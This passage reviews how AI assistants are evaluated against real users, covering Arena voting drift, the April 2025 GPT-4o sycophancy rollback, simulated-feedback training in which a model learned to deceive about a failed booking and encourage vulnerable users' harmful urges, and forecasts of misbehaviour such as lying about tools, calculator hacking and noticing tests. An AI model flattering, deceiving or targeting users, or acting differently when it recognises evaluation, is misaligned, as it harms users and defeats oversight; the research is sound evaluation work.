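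In a conversation about taxes, for example, the user rated the similarity 2 out of 5, while the outsiders gave it an average of 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suspect that the user felt a need to adapt to the model's casual tone, while the outsiders noticed that the two ended up writing alike. All the conversations in this study were social or exploratory, whereas in a task such as repairing a program, an outsider can at least test the result by running it.

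### What language models expect people to like

LLM judges are even further removed from the user than human outsiders are. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, studied whether language models can identify what a real public likes. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Quora, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu, and ranked the answers to each question by readers' votes. The paper uses "AI preference" to mean the qualities that language models associate with popular answers, not a rater's choice between two models.

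The researchers asked language models to write answers aimed at four levels of popularity. For the more popular levels, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. On the real sites, popular answers stood out for emotion and memorable expression, while explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes. A formula fitted to the AI-written answers ranked other AI-written answers by intended popularity almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but the correlation was −0.07 on real answers.

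Zhang and colleagues also had four language models judge the real answers directly. DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Llama ranked them no better than chance, and Claude did only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.18.

Votes on these sites are an imperfect standard. Ranking answers within a question removes the effect of traffic differences between questions, but an answer can still collect more votes because its writer posted it early. Popular answers also aren't necessarily useful.

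A heavily reasoned style was associated with fewer votes on the sites, but AI answers in that style still did well in a side-by-side test with 100 people. Participants chose the AI answer over a real one 60% of the time when asked which they would like or endorse, although they thought the AI answer was the more human one in only 7% of comparisons. Nobody posted the AI answers on the sites, so the study can't show how readers there would have voted on them. Still, it gives developers good reason to check an LLM judge against a particular public before using it to predict what that public will like.

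### Standards that rise over time

A test with the right prompts and people can still go out of date if people start to expect more. Chen and colleagues looked for this change in 1,260,967 Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, using only pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that received at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

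A change in who visits the site can't fully explain the rise in votes rejecting both answers. When Chen and colleagues used anonymized network addresses to follow the same voters over time, the share of such votes still rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Each month's newcomers were also 1.25 percentage points more likely than the previous month's to reject both answers in their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make people harsher in the next, which suggests that their standards adjusted slowly.

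Visitors might instead have started to ask harder questions. The records didn't include the prompts, but they did include labels for language, subject and difficulty. Adjusting for these labels and for the length of the prompt and conversation reduced the rise only to 1.57 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30. Prompts could still have become harder in ways the labels miss. The votes also don't show whether people demand better answers or have become better at spotting faults.

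Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. This share did not reflect how much the models improved over the same period. A typical model from the end of the period would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from the beginning.

### Why a ranking can outlast a standard

Between January and August 2024, the estimated change in the stronger model's share of decisive votes (votes for one of the two answers) was zero, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period.

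In Chen and colleagues' description of voting, a rater's threshold for accepting an answer can rise without changing which of two answers seems better. Suppose A's answer has a quality of 6 and B's a quality of 5. A rater with a threshold of 4 votes for A. If the threshold rises to 7, the same rater rejects both answers but still thinks A's is better. Judging whether an answer is acceptable requires a mental standard that experience can change, while choosing between two answers only requires comparing what is on the screen.

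This doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, because a higher threshold changes which comparisons produce a decisive vote. Suppose the stronger model wins 60% of decisive votes on easy prompts and 75% on an equal number of hard ones, for an overall share of 67.5%. If half of the votes on hard prompts become "both are bad", the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes falls to 65%, even though nobody has changed their mind about which answer is better. The flat trend in 2024 suggests that this had little effect on Arena that year. In 2023 the stronger model's share did fall, at one point to 9.4 percentage points below its May level, but there were few votes and few models then.

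Rising standards can also shrink the gaps between scores. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as a tie, worth half a win to each model. Suppose a model wins two thirds of decisive votes against its rival, and 19% of all votes are ordinary ties. If "both are bad" rises from 15.5% to 23.3% of votes and decisive votes fall by the same amount, the model's lead shrinks from about 77 points to 68. The model still ranks above its rival, but a reader comparing the two leads would wrongly conclude that the rival had been catching up.

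### Correcting the drift with unchanged models

Models that have not changed can serve as a reference for measuring the drift. For each one, Chen and colleagues estimated how the share of "both are bad" votes changed from month to month in pairs that did not include it, and subtracted this change from the model's own results. If a model's share of such votes rises from 15% to 22% while the share in the other pairs rises by 6 points, only 1 point of the increase could be due to the model itself.

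Eighteen models had enough votes for this test. None had changed, but before the correction 17 of them appeared to be getting significantly worse. After the correction, only three still did, and the average rise shrank from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

The correction assumes that standards rise equally for all models. If people became stricter only about code, the correction would remove too little from the results of a model that is weak at coding. The reference models also receive new prompts each month, so the effect of harder prompts could be mistaken for stricter rating. Chen and colleagues suggest that a better reference would be a saved set of prompts and answers shown to raters at intervals.

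Whether to remove the drift depends on what the developer wants to know. If complaints increase after an update, removing it helps to show whether the new version is worse. It should stay in when the developer wants to know whether users are satisfied today, because their needs may have grown. Drift also affects training on answers labelled good or bad, as in KTO. If a developer combines labels from 2023 and 2024, answers of the same quality may be labelled good in the first year and bad in the second.

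### Combining weights with predictions

Reweighting can correct for the wrong mix of raters or prompts if the weights are accurate. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) combines reweighting with predicted ratings, so the result can still be accurate if only the weights or only the predictions are wrong.

Let W describe a rater and the text they rate, and let Y be the rating. The developer has ratings from a test, but from deployment has only the descriptions. Reweighting multiplies each rating in the test by

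α(W) = ω(W) / π(W),

where ω(W) is how many times as common W is in deployment as in the test, and π(W) is the probability that such a rater completes the rating. If half of the older raters give up, for example, each one who finishes counts twice.

The alternative is to train a model on the test data to predict ratings. Its prediction, μ(W), can then fill in the missing ratings from deployment. Guerdan and colleagues make the predictions more accurate by adding ratings from an LLM judge that they instruct to act as a person with the rater's characteristics. The combined estimate is

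(average of μ(W) in deployment) + (average of α(W) × (Y − μ(W)) in the test),

where unfinished ratings count as zero in the second average. The second part uses real ratings to measure how wrong the predictions are, and corrects for it.

In an invented example, 80% of the raters in a test are young and 20% are old, while 40% of users are young and 60% are old. Young people rate the model 4 on average and old people rate it 3, so the average rating is 3.8 in the test but would be 3.4 in deployment. If everyone finishes, the test average can be corrected to 3.4 by giving young raters a weight of 0.5 (40% divided by 80%) and old raters a weight of 3 (60% divided by 20%).

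| Predicted ratings | Weights | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong: 4 for everyone | Correct | 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 |
| Correct | Wrong: 1 for everyone | 3.4 + 0 = 3.4 |
| Wrong: 4 for everyone | Wrong: 1 for everyone | 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 |

Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it is correct if either the predictions or the weights are correct. In simulations, some based on real ratings, Guerdan and colleagues found that its confidence intervals remained reliable under more sampling bias than those of existing methods. Intervals based only on the LLM judge's ratings, or only on unweighted human ratings, were not reliable.

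The method still assumes that the same kind of person would give the same text the same rating in the test and in deployment. This assumption fails when standards rise, because last year's raters can match this year's users in every recorded characteristic and still be easier to please. It may also fail when people who took no part in a conversation rate it on the user's behalf. Recording whether each rater took part would help only if some of the test's raters had rated their own conversations.

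As with simple reweighting, the test must cover every kind of person and prompt that matters. The estimate becomes too imprecise to use if the test and deployment prompts overlap as little as WildChat prompts from different places do.

When all the assumptions hold, the developer learns the average rating users would give, but not whether the answers helped them. The same formula works if Y records whether people completed their task, but someone then has to measure this in the test. Checking whether people behave the same way in both settings requires at least some data from deployment.

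## Whether feedback from live users is a better guide

The developer of a released assistant already has data from its use. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and sometimes choose between two answers, and OpenAI can see how they use the product. This feedback comes from the people the assistant is meant to serve, who write their own prompts and judge the answers by current standards. An A/B test also makes the comparison between two versions fair, because both get similar users and tasks.

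Live feedback removes most of the distribution shift between evaluation and deployment. It improves validity less, because a user who has just read an answer often knows no more about its consequences than a paid rater would. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI released a model that users had liked in an A/B test, then withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested its April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

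One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But clicks can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 8 points on the main reward and 5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main reward and 9 on clicks.

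| Weight on users' clicks | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training favours flattery once the weight on clicks exceeds one third. Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight away from the main reward would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make training favour flattery.

The new version did well on most of OpenAI's usual offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, here covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, their usage and their choices between two answers. Some experts who tried the model by hand thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of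 sycophancy before, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI gave the good evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' doubts.

The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

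Distribution shift is an unlikely explanation for this failure, because the people in the A/B test were ChatGPT users with their own prompts. OpenAI's accounts give no approval figures for the test or the release, but nothing in them suggests that users liked the new version less after release than during the test. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Short-term approval therefore probably did carry over from the small test to the full release, but it was the wrong thing to measure, and a larger A/B test with the same metrics would have reduced the margin of error without correcting that mistake.

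The test was also a poor check on the training because both used clicks on the thumbs buttons. If a model learns to get more thumbs-up clicks by flattering users, a test that counts those clicks will record the flattery as an improvement.

Live users still helped expose the problem, since their feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored that weekend. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of feedback this was.

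OpenAI promised several changes:

- Poor behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when A/B tests look good.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the decision.
- Some updates go first to users who volunteer to test them.
- Release tests cover sycophancy.
- Announcements describe even small updates and their known limitations.

It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. This should help when users later discover that advice was bad, but not when they never find out, as happened with most of the Claude users who had come to believe conspiracy theories.

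### Training on simulated clicks

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the incident can't show what a reward for clicks does by itself. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied such a reward in a simulation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost every case. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers used KTO to train the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

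| What the simulated user wanted | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encouragement | Encourage the user and leave out the dangers |
| A booking, which failed because of an error the user could not see | No mention of the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it at first | Play down the harm so that more users tried it |
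| Discussion of a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The false booking is another case of partial observability, because the user rates the conversation before learning that there is no ticket.

In the first experiments, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people discussing a drug problem. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the drug-problem experiment with only a small share of such users. The model received a short description of each user, which for this group implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when the group made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not imply that these users were gullible.

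This could easily look like progress in an A/B test. If the approval rate rose from 50% to 90% among the 2% and stayed the same for everyone else, the overall rate would rise by 0.8 points. Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem either, since the model trained with 2% of such users scored about the same on them as the original.

Live feedback is riskier than ratings from paid raters in that a model can learn to treat users differently, based on clues about each person in their conversations. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so from ratings it can only learn habits that please raters on average.

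The researchers tried two remedies. When they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The model's benchmark scores improved, however, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the ticket and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

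No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues designed the ratings to be exploitable. Their results show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how common such users are. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to one small model.

### How people rate agreement, and what it does to them

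Real people reward agreement, even when they aren't especially gullible. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models endorsed their behaviour 51% of the time.

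The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round live chat with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the AI took their side.

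| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All these differences are statistically significant. In the live chats, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher, and those who talked to it were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise put things right. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault in 75% of these messages, compared with 50% for those whose behaviour the AI had endorsed.

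Participants each rated one response or conversation instead of choosing between two, but a developer who trained on their ratings would still reward answers that made people less willing to repair a conflict. Participants also had a personal stake, which helps people judge answers in some tasks but here gave them a reason to prefer answers that took their side.

People may not notice that a model is flattering them. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants apparently could not tell when the AI was too agreeable, partly because the models rarely said outright that the user was right. For example, when a test question described pretending to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model replied that this seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Participants often described sycophantic models as objective or fair, and the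 effects of sycophancy were stronger among those who saw the adviser as more objective. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence.

In the live-chat experiment, unlike in the other two, nobody established who had been at fault in participants' own conflicts, so some of those who became surer of themselves may have been right. The researchers also compared endorsement only with criticism, because people often took neutral replies as approval. A tactful adviser who raised the other person's point of view might be rated as highly as a flatterer, but the experiments don't test this. They also measured what people intended to do about a conflict but didn't check whether they did it.

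In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions parts of the method and interpretation. Meng questions which people the models should be compared with, since a friend might respond differently from strangers on Reddit. Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that uninvolved people are a reasonable comparison because users often see AI as a neutral source, but they accept that no single human standard fits every role people give AI. The choice of comparison affects how sycophantic the models seem, but not the experimental finding that people gave higher ratings to answers that made them less willing to repair a conflict.

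### Who gives feedback and who comes back

Even in an A/B test, the people who click a rating are not a random sample of each model's users. Suppose model A satisfies 80% of its users and model B satisfies 70%. For both models, 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. But only 2% of A's satisfied users click thumbs-up, compared with 4% of B's, because B's tone is warmer and people feel like thanking it.

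| Per 1,000 users | Satisfied | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up as a share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| Model B | 700 | 28 | 30 | 48% |

Model B gets the better score even though it satisfies fewer people, and collecting feedback from more users would not change this. Counting thumbs-down clicks per 1,000 users would rank the models correctly here, but that measure fails if B's warmth also makes dissatisfied people reluctant to complain.

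Written reactions are also rare and mostly negative. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 148,715 conversations from WildChat. All had more than one exchange, since a user who leaves after the first answer has written no reaction to it. About 12.8% contained such a sign, with dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. People who get what they want often leave without comment, so these counts don't show that most users were unhappy.

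Usage data cover everyone, including people who never click or comment, but they are harder to interpret. Someone may send fewer messages because the first answer solved the problem, or more because it didn't. People may also return out of habit, or because the assistant stores their earlier work. Randomly assigning users to two versions spreads habitual users evenly between them, so habit can't make one version look better. But habit can hide a difference if people keep using a worse version for the few weeks a test lasts.

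More use can also be a bad sign, as when content keeps people scrolling after they have lost interest. In the live-chat experiment, people were about 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic model. If they did return more often, a developer who chose models by return visits would pick the one that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

### Learning from what users write next

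Unlike a click, a user's next message can show what was wrong with an answer. Shi and colleagues turn such messages into training data. GPT-4o checks each message against 18 criteria, nine for satisfaction (such as thanks or praise) and nine for dissatisfaction (such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error). When a message expresses dissatisfaction, the answer that prompted it becomes the worse answer in a training pair. GPT-4o then summarizes what the user wanted and uses the summary to write a better answer. In another version of the data, the model to be trained writes both answers. The researchers also instruct the models to keep the better answer safe, because some users want harmful content.

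This produced 20,281 pairs. The complaints are real, but the users never saw the replacement answers, so we can only guess whether those would have satisfied them. GPT-4o also made mistakes in finding the complaints. Its agreement with human experts was moderate for dissatisfaction (Cohen's kappa of 0.50) and better for satisfaction (0.69).

The researchers trained three small models on these pairs and compared them with models trained on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of prompts for which GPT-4o had chosen the better of two answers. The table gives results for the versions in which GPT-4o wrote the better answers. Each figure is a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers.

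| Model | Before training | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on users' complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% |

Most of the improvement also came from ordinary data without user feedback. Shi and colleagues write that their models consistently outperform those trained on UltraFeedback, but this version of Qwen 2 did not.

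Another test compared the models on 540 prompts from WildChat users whose conversations were not in the training data, again with a GPT-4 model as the judge. Llama 3 trained on complaints beat Llama 3 trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. When the judge also received a summary of what the user had wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8%. This suggests that complaints contain information that an LLM judge would otherwise miss. But the judge agreed with human experts on only 57% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 63%. The original users did not rate any of the new answers.

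Complaints are most useful when people can see what went wrong. Dissatisfied users most often asked for revisions or pointed out factual errors, and a user who reports an error has presumably checked the answer or already knew better. The method can't detect the problem when users never discover that an answer misled them, and it would even count someone as satisfied if they thanked a model for taking their side in a quarrel.

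Shi and colleagues cite *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) as a recent example of learning preferences from natural conversations. OpenAI also learns from live users. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 launched with a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI continually trains the router on signals such as when users switch models, which answers they prefer, and measured correctness. Switching models suggests that the router chose badly, while measured correctness is a check that doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased.

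### Sycophancy tests before release

Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI measured sycophancy directly. It gave the model conversations that resembled real use, scored the answers for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward in training. It reported results from both a fixed set of prompts and early A/B tests.

| Measurement | GPT-4o | Main GPT-5 model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 |
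| Sycophantic answers to free users in A/B tests | – | 69% fewer than GPT-4o |
| Sycophantic answers to paying users in A/B tests | – | 75% fewer than GPT-4o |

The sycophancy score on fixed prompts fell by 64%, so the improvement carried over well to live use, although the two measures may not be directly comparable. OpenAI made the comparison with the latest GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn. It also gives no absolute rate for live use, so sycophantic answers could still be common or very rare.

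These A/B tests used live traffic differently from those of April 2025. OpenAI measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers to users' real prompts, instead of relying on whether users had liked the answers. This also avoids the problem of unusual people giving most of the feedback, because the sample includes answers that nobody rated.

The result then depends on how the developer defines and detects sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the reduction but warns that training against a sycophancy score could teach a model to flatter people in ways they don't notice. Similarly, in the booking experiment, filtering out lies led the model to steer users away instead. A developer can reduce this risk by also testing the model with a measure not used in its training.

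OpenAI has since added tests for related problems. In April 2025 its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published that October, reports that work with more than 170 mental-health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The addendum also introduces tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who may have delusions or mania. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of emotional reliance for users under 18.

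OpenAI built these later tests from difficult cases and warns that their error rates don't represent ordinary use. The tests can show whether a new model handles such conversations better than the last one, but not how many users still get a bad answer. Estimating that number requires a random sample of real conversations and a grader who can recognize subtle flattery, such as the reply about pretending to be unemployed for two years.

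## Testing candidate models on real traffic

Developers can randomly sample a new model's conversations with users only after its release, when any bad answers have already reached them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes a way to estimate before release how often a model will misbehave. The new model writes the next answer in conversations that people had with the previous model, and no user sees these answers.

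### How a deployment simulation works

Suppose someone asked the previous model for a recipe and then asked it to halve the quantities. The simulation keeps the recipe and the second request, deletes everything after that, and gives the rest to the new model. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the previous model, Y, and cut each conversation off after the sampled message.
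2. Have the candidate model, X, write the next answer.
3. Search these answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Have a grader, a language model with fixed instructions, label each answer for every known kind of misbehaviour. Record the rates as a forecast and stop changing it.
5. After release, apply the same grader to X's real conversations and compare the rates.

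For a category of misbehaviour c, the predicted rate r_c(X → Y) is the share of X's answers to Y's old conversations that the grader labels as c. The realized rate r_c(X) is the share it labels as c in X's real conversations. The error factor for two rates r₁ and r₂ is

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁).

A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 answers has an error factor of 2 whether the realized rate is 5 or 20 per 100,000. The ratio between the forecast and realized rates would be infinite if the grader found no cases, so the researchers estimate a rate from K cases in N answers as (K + ½)/(N + 1).

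The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked eleven categories of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. GPT-5 graded the conversations. There was one forecast for each of the 20 categories for each of three new releases, making 60 in total.

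The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release, but replaced them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team had looked at the actual rates by then, so the new forecasts were blind, though not strictly made before release.

### Forecasting which way a rate will move

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Both methods cover nine categories of disallowed content. Across the three releases, the actual rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted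 the direction of 84% of changes this large.

The comparison between the two methods depends on only five of the 13 changes, because they agreed on the other eight. The simulation was right on all five, but a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.06 even if the five are independent. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where Challenging Prompts found no unsafe answers from either the old or the new model and so forecast no change. The simulation predicted 1.3 extremist answers per 100,000 for each new model, so these three forecasts probably depended on a handful of answers. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation made 8 correct forecasts and Challenging Prompts made 9, neither much better than guessing.

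The 60 predicted and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are so much more common than others that any forecast that puts the common ones above the rare ones will have a high correlation. In every 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 presented something as fact that its own reasoning contradicted 322 times, but mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested only about 2 times. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

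### Where the forecasts failed

A developer can assume unchanged rates at no cost, so a simulation should do better than that to be worth running. The researchers had made this their main hypothesis for GPT-5.4, and the results did not support it. They scored a forecast p against K cases in N real answers with

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (one-sided p = 0.66). Its typical error was about the same too. The median error factor was 1.5 for both forecasts.

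The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, realized | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

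In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast of its rate was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about 3. The forecast for emotional reliance was a small fall, but the rate more than doubled. Of the 20 categories, emotional reliance is one of the closest to the harm a model can do by pleasing its users.

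Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed substantially. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But a developer learns which rates changed only after release. Before release, the developer knows only which changes the simulation predicts. It predicted a change from GPT-5.2's realized rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in 8 categories, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in 5 of them.

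To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own users' real conversations. The prompts and the model were the same as in deployment, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error factor would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was using different software from ChatGPT's to generate the answers, and they say they have since corrected this. Another forecast is needed to measure how much the correction helps.

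Changes in traffic are another limitation. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week during a single model's release than it changed between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

In a retrospective test, the automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour had one success. It found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, in a simulation of that release, so OpenAI could have caught it beforehand. But calculator hacking was fairly common, whereas a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

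The sample also leaves out much professional use. It excludes business accounts, the coding tool Codex, software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, such as when someone uploads a lease and asks what it means.

### Whether models recognize a test

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. A model that can tell may behave differently, in which case its test results won't carry over to deployment. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of transcripts from real use. The tests included well-known benchmarks in coding and mathematics as well as safety tests. GPT-5.2 could usually recognise them by obvious features of their format,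 such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In two groups of safety tests, the model wrote that it was being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how someone might be checking or scoring its work in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. In simulated deployments, the rates on all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

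In this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A new model might detect that the earlier answers in a conversation are not in its own style. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.4 was continuing GPT-5.2's conversations and the predicted rate at which it would mention being tested, 2.7 per 100,000, was close to the actual rate of 2.2.

### Outside evaluators and models that use tools

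Only developers have access to recent private conversations, so the researchers repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset for each of three models. The average error factor rose from 1.75 to 2.44. In 63.9% of cases, predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave more often, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the error factor for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

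WildChat contains only conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may predict misbehaviour less well for other companies' models. Still, an outsider with only public data can use it to get a rough idea of which failures are common.

Simulation is harder when a model acts on the world, because letting an unreleased model edit live code or send messages could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of each action, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. A separate model then judged which session was real and which was simulated. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool results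 and read-only network services.

### Misbehaviour and usefulness

Deployment simulation forecasts how often a grader will find misbehaviour, not how much users will benefit. An answer can have none of the 20 faults and still be useless. The person who wrote the prompt also never sees the new answer, so they can't act on it or complain about it.

The 20 categories don't include ordinary flattery either, only related but more extreme behaviors such as reinforcing a delusion. Even perfect forecasts for these categories could have missed much of what was wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A developer could add a grader for flattery, and the simulation would then estimate how often users would encounter it. Adding a grader for usefulness is harder, because the grader usually has no more information than a rater about what happened after the user got the response.

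### Agent Arena

In June 2026, Arena (2026) began collecting people's reactions to models' work through Agent Arena, a ranking of models as agents. An agent carries out a task in many steps with tools such as web search or a command line. A visitor might ask for a working website or an analysis of some files. Agent Arena assigns one model at random to each session, without naming it, so the visitor has no second answer to compare with.

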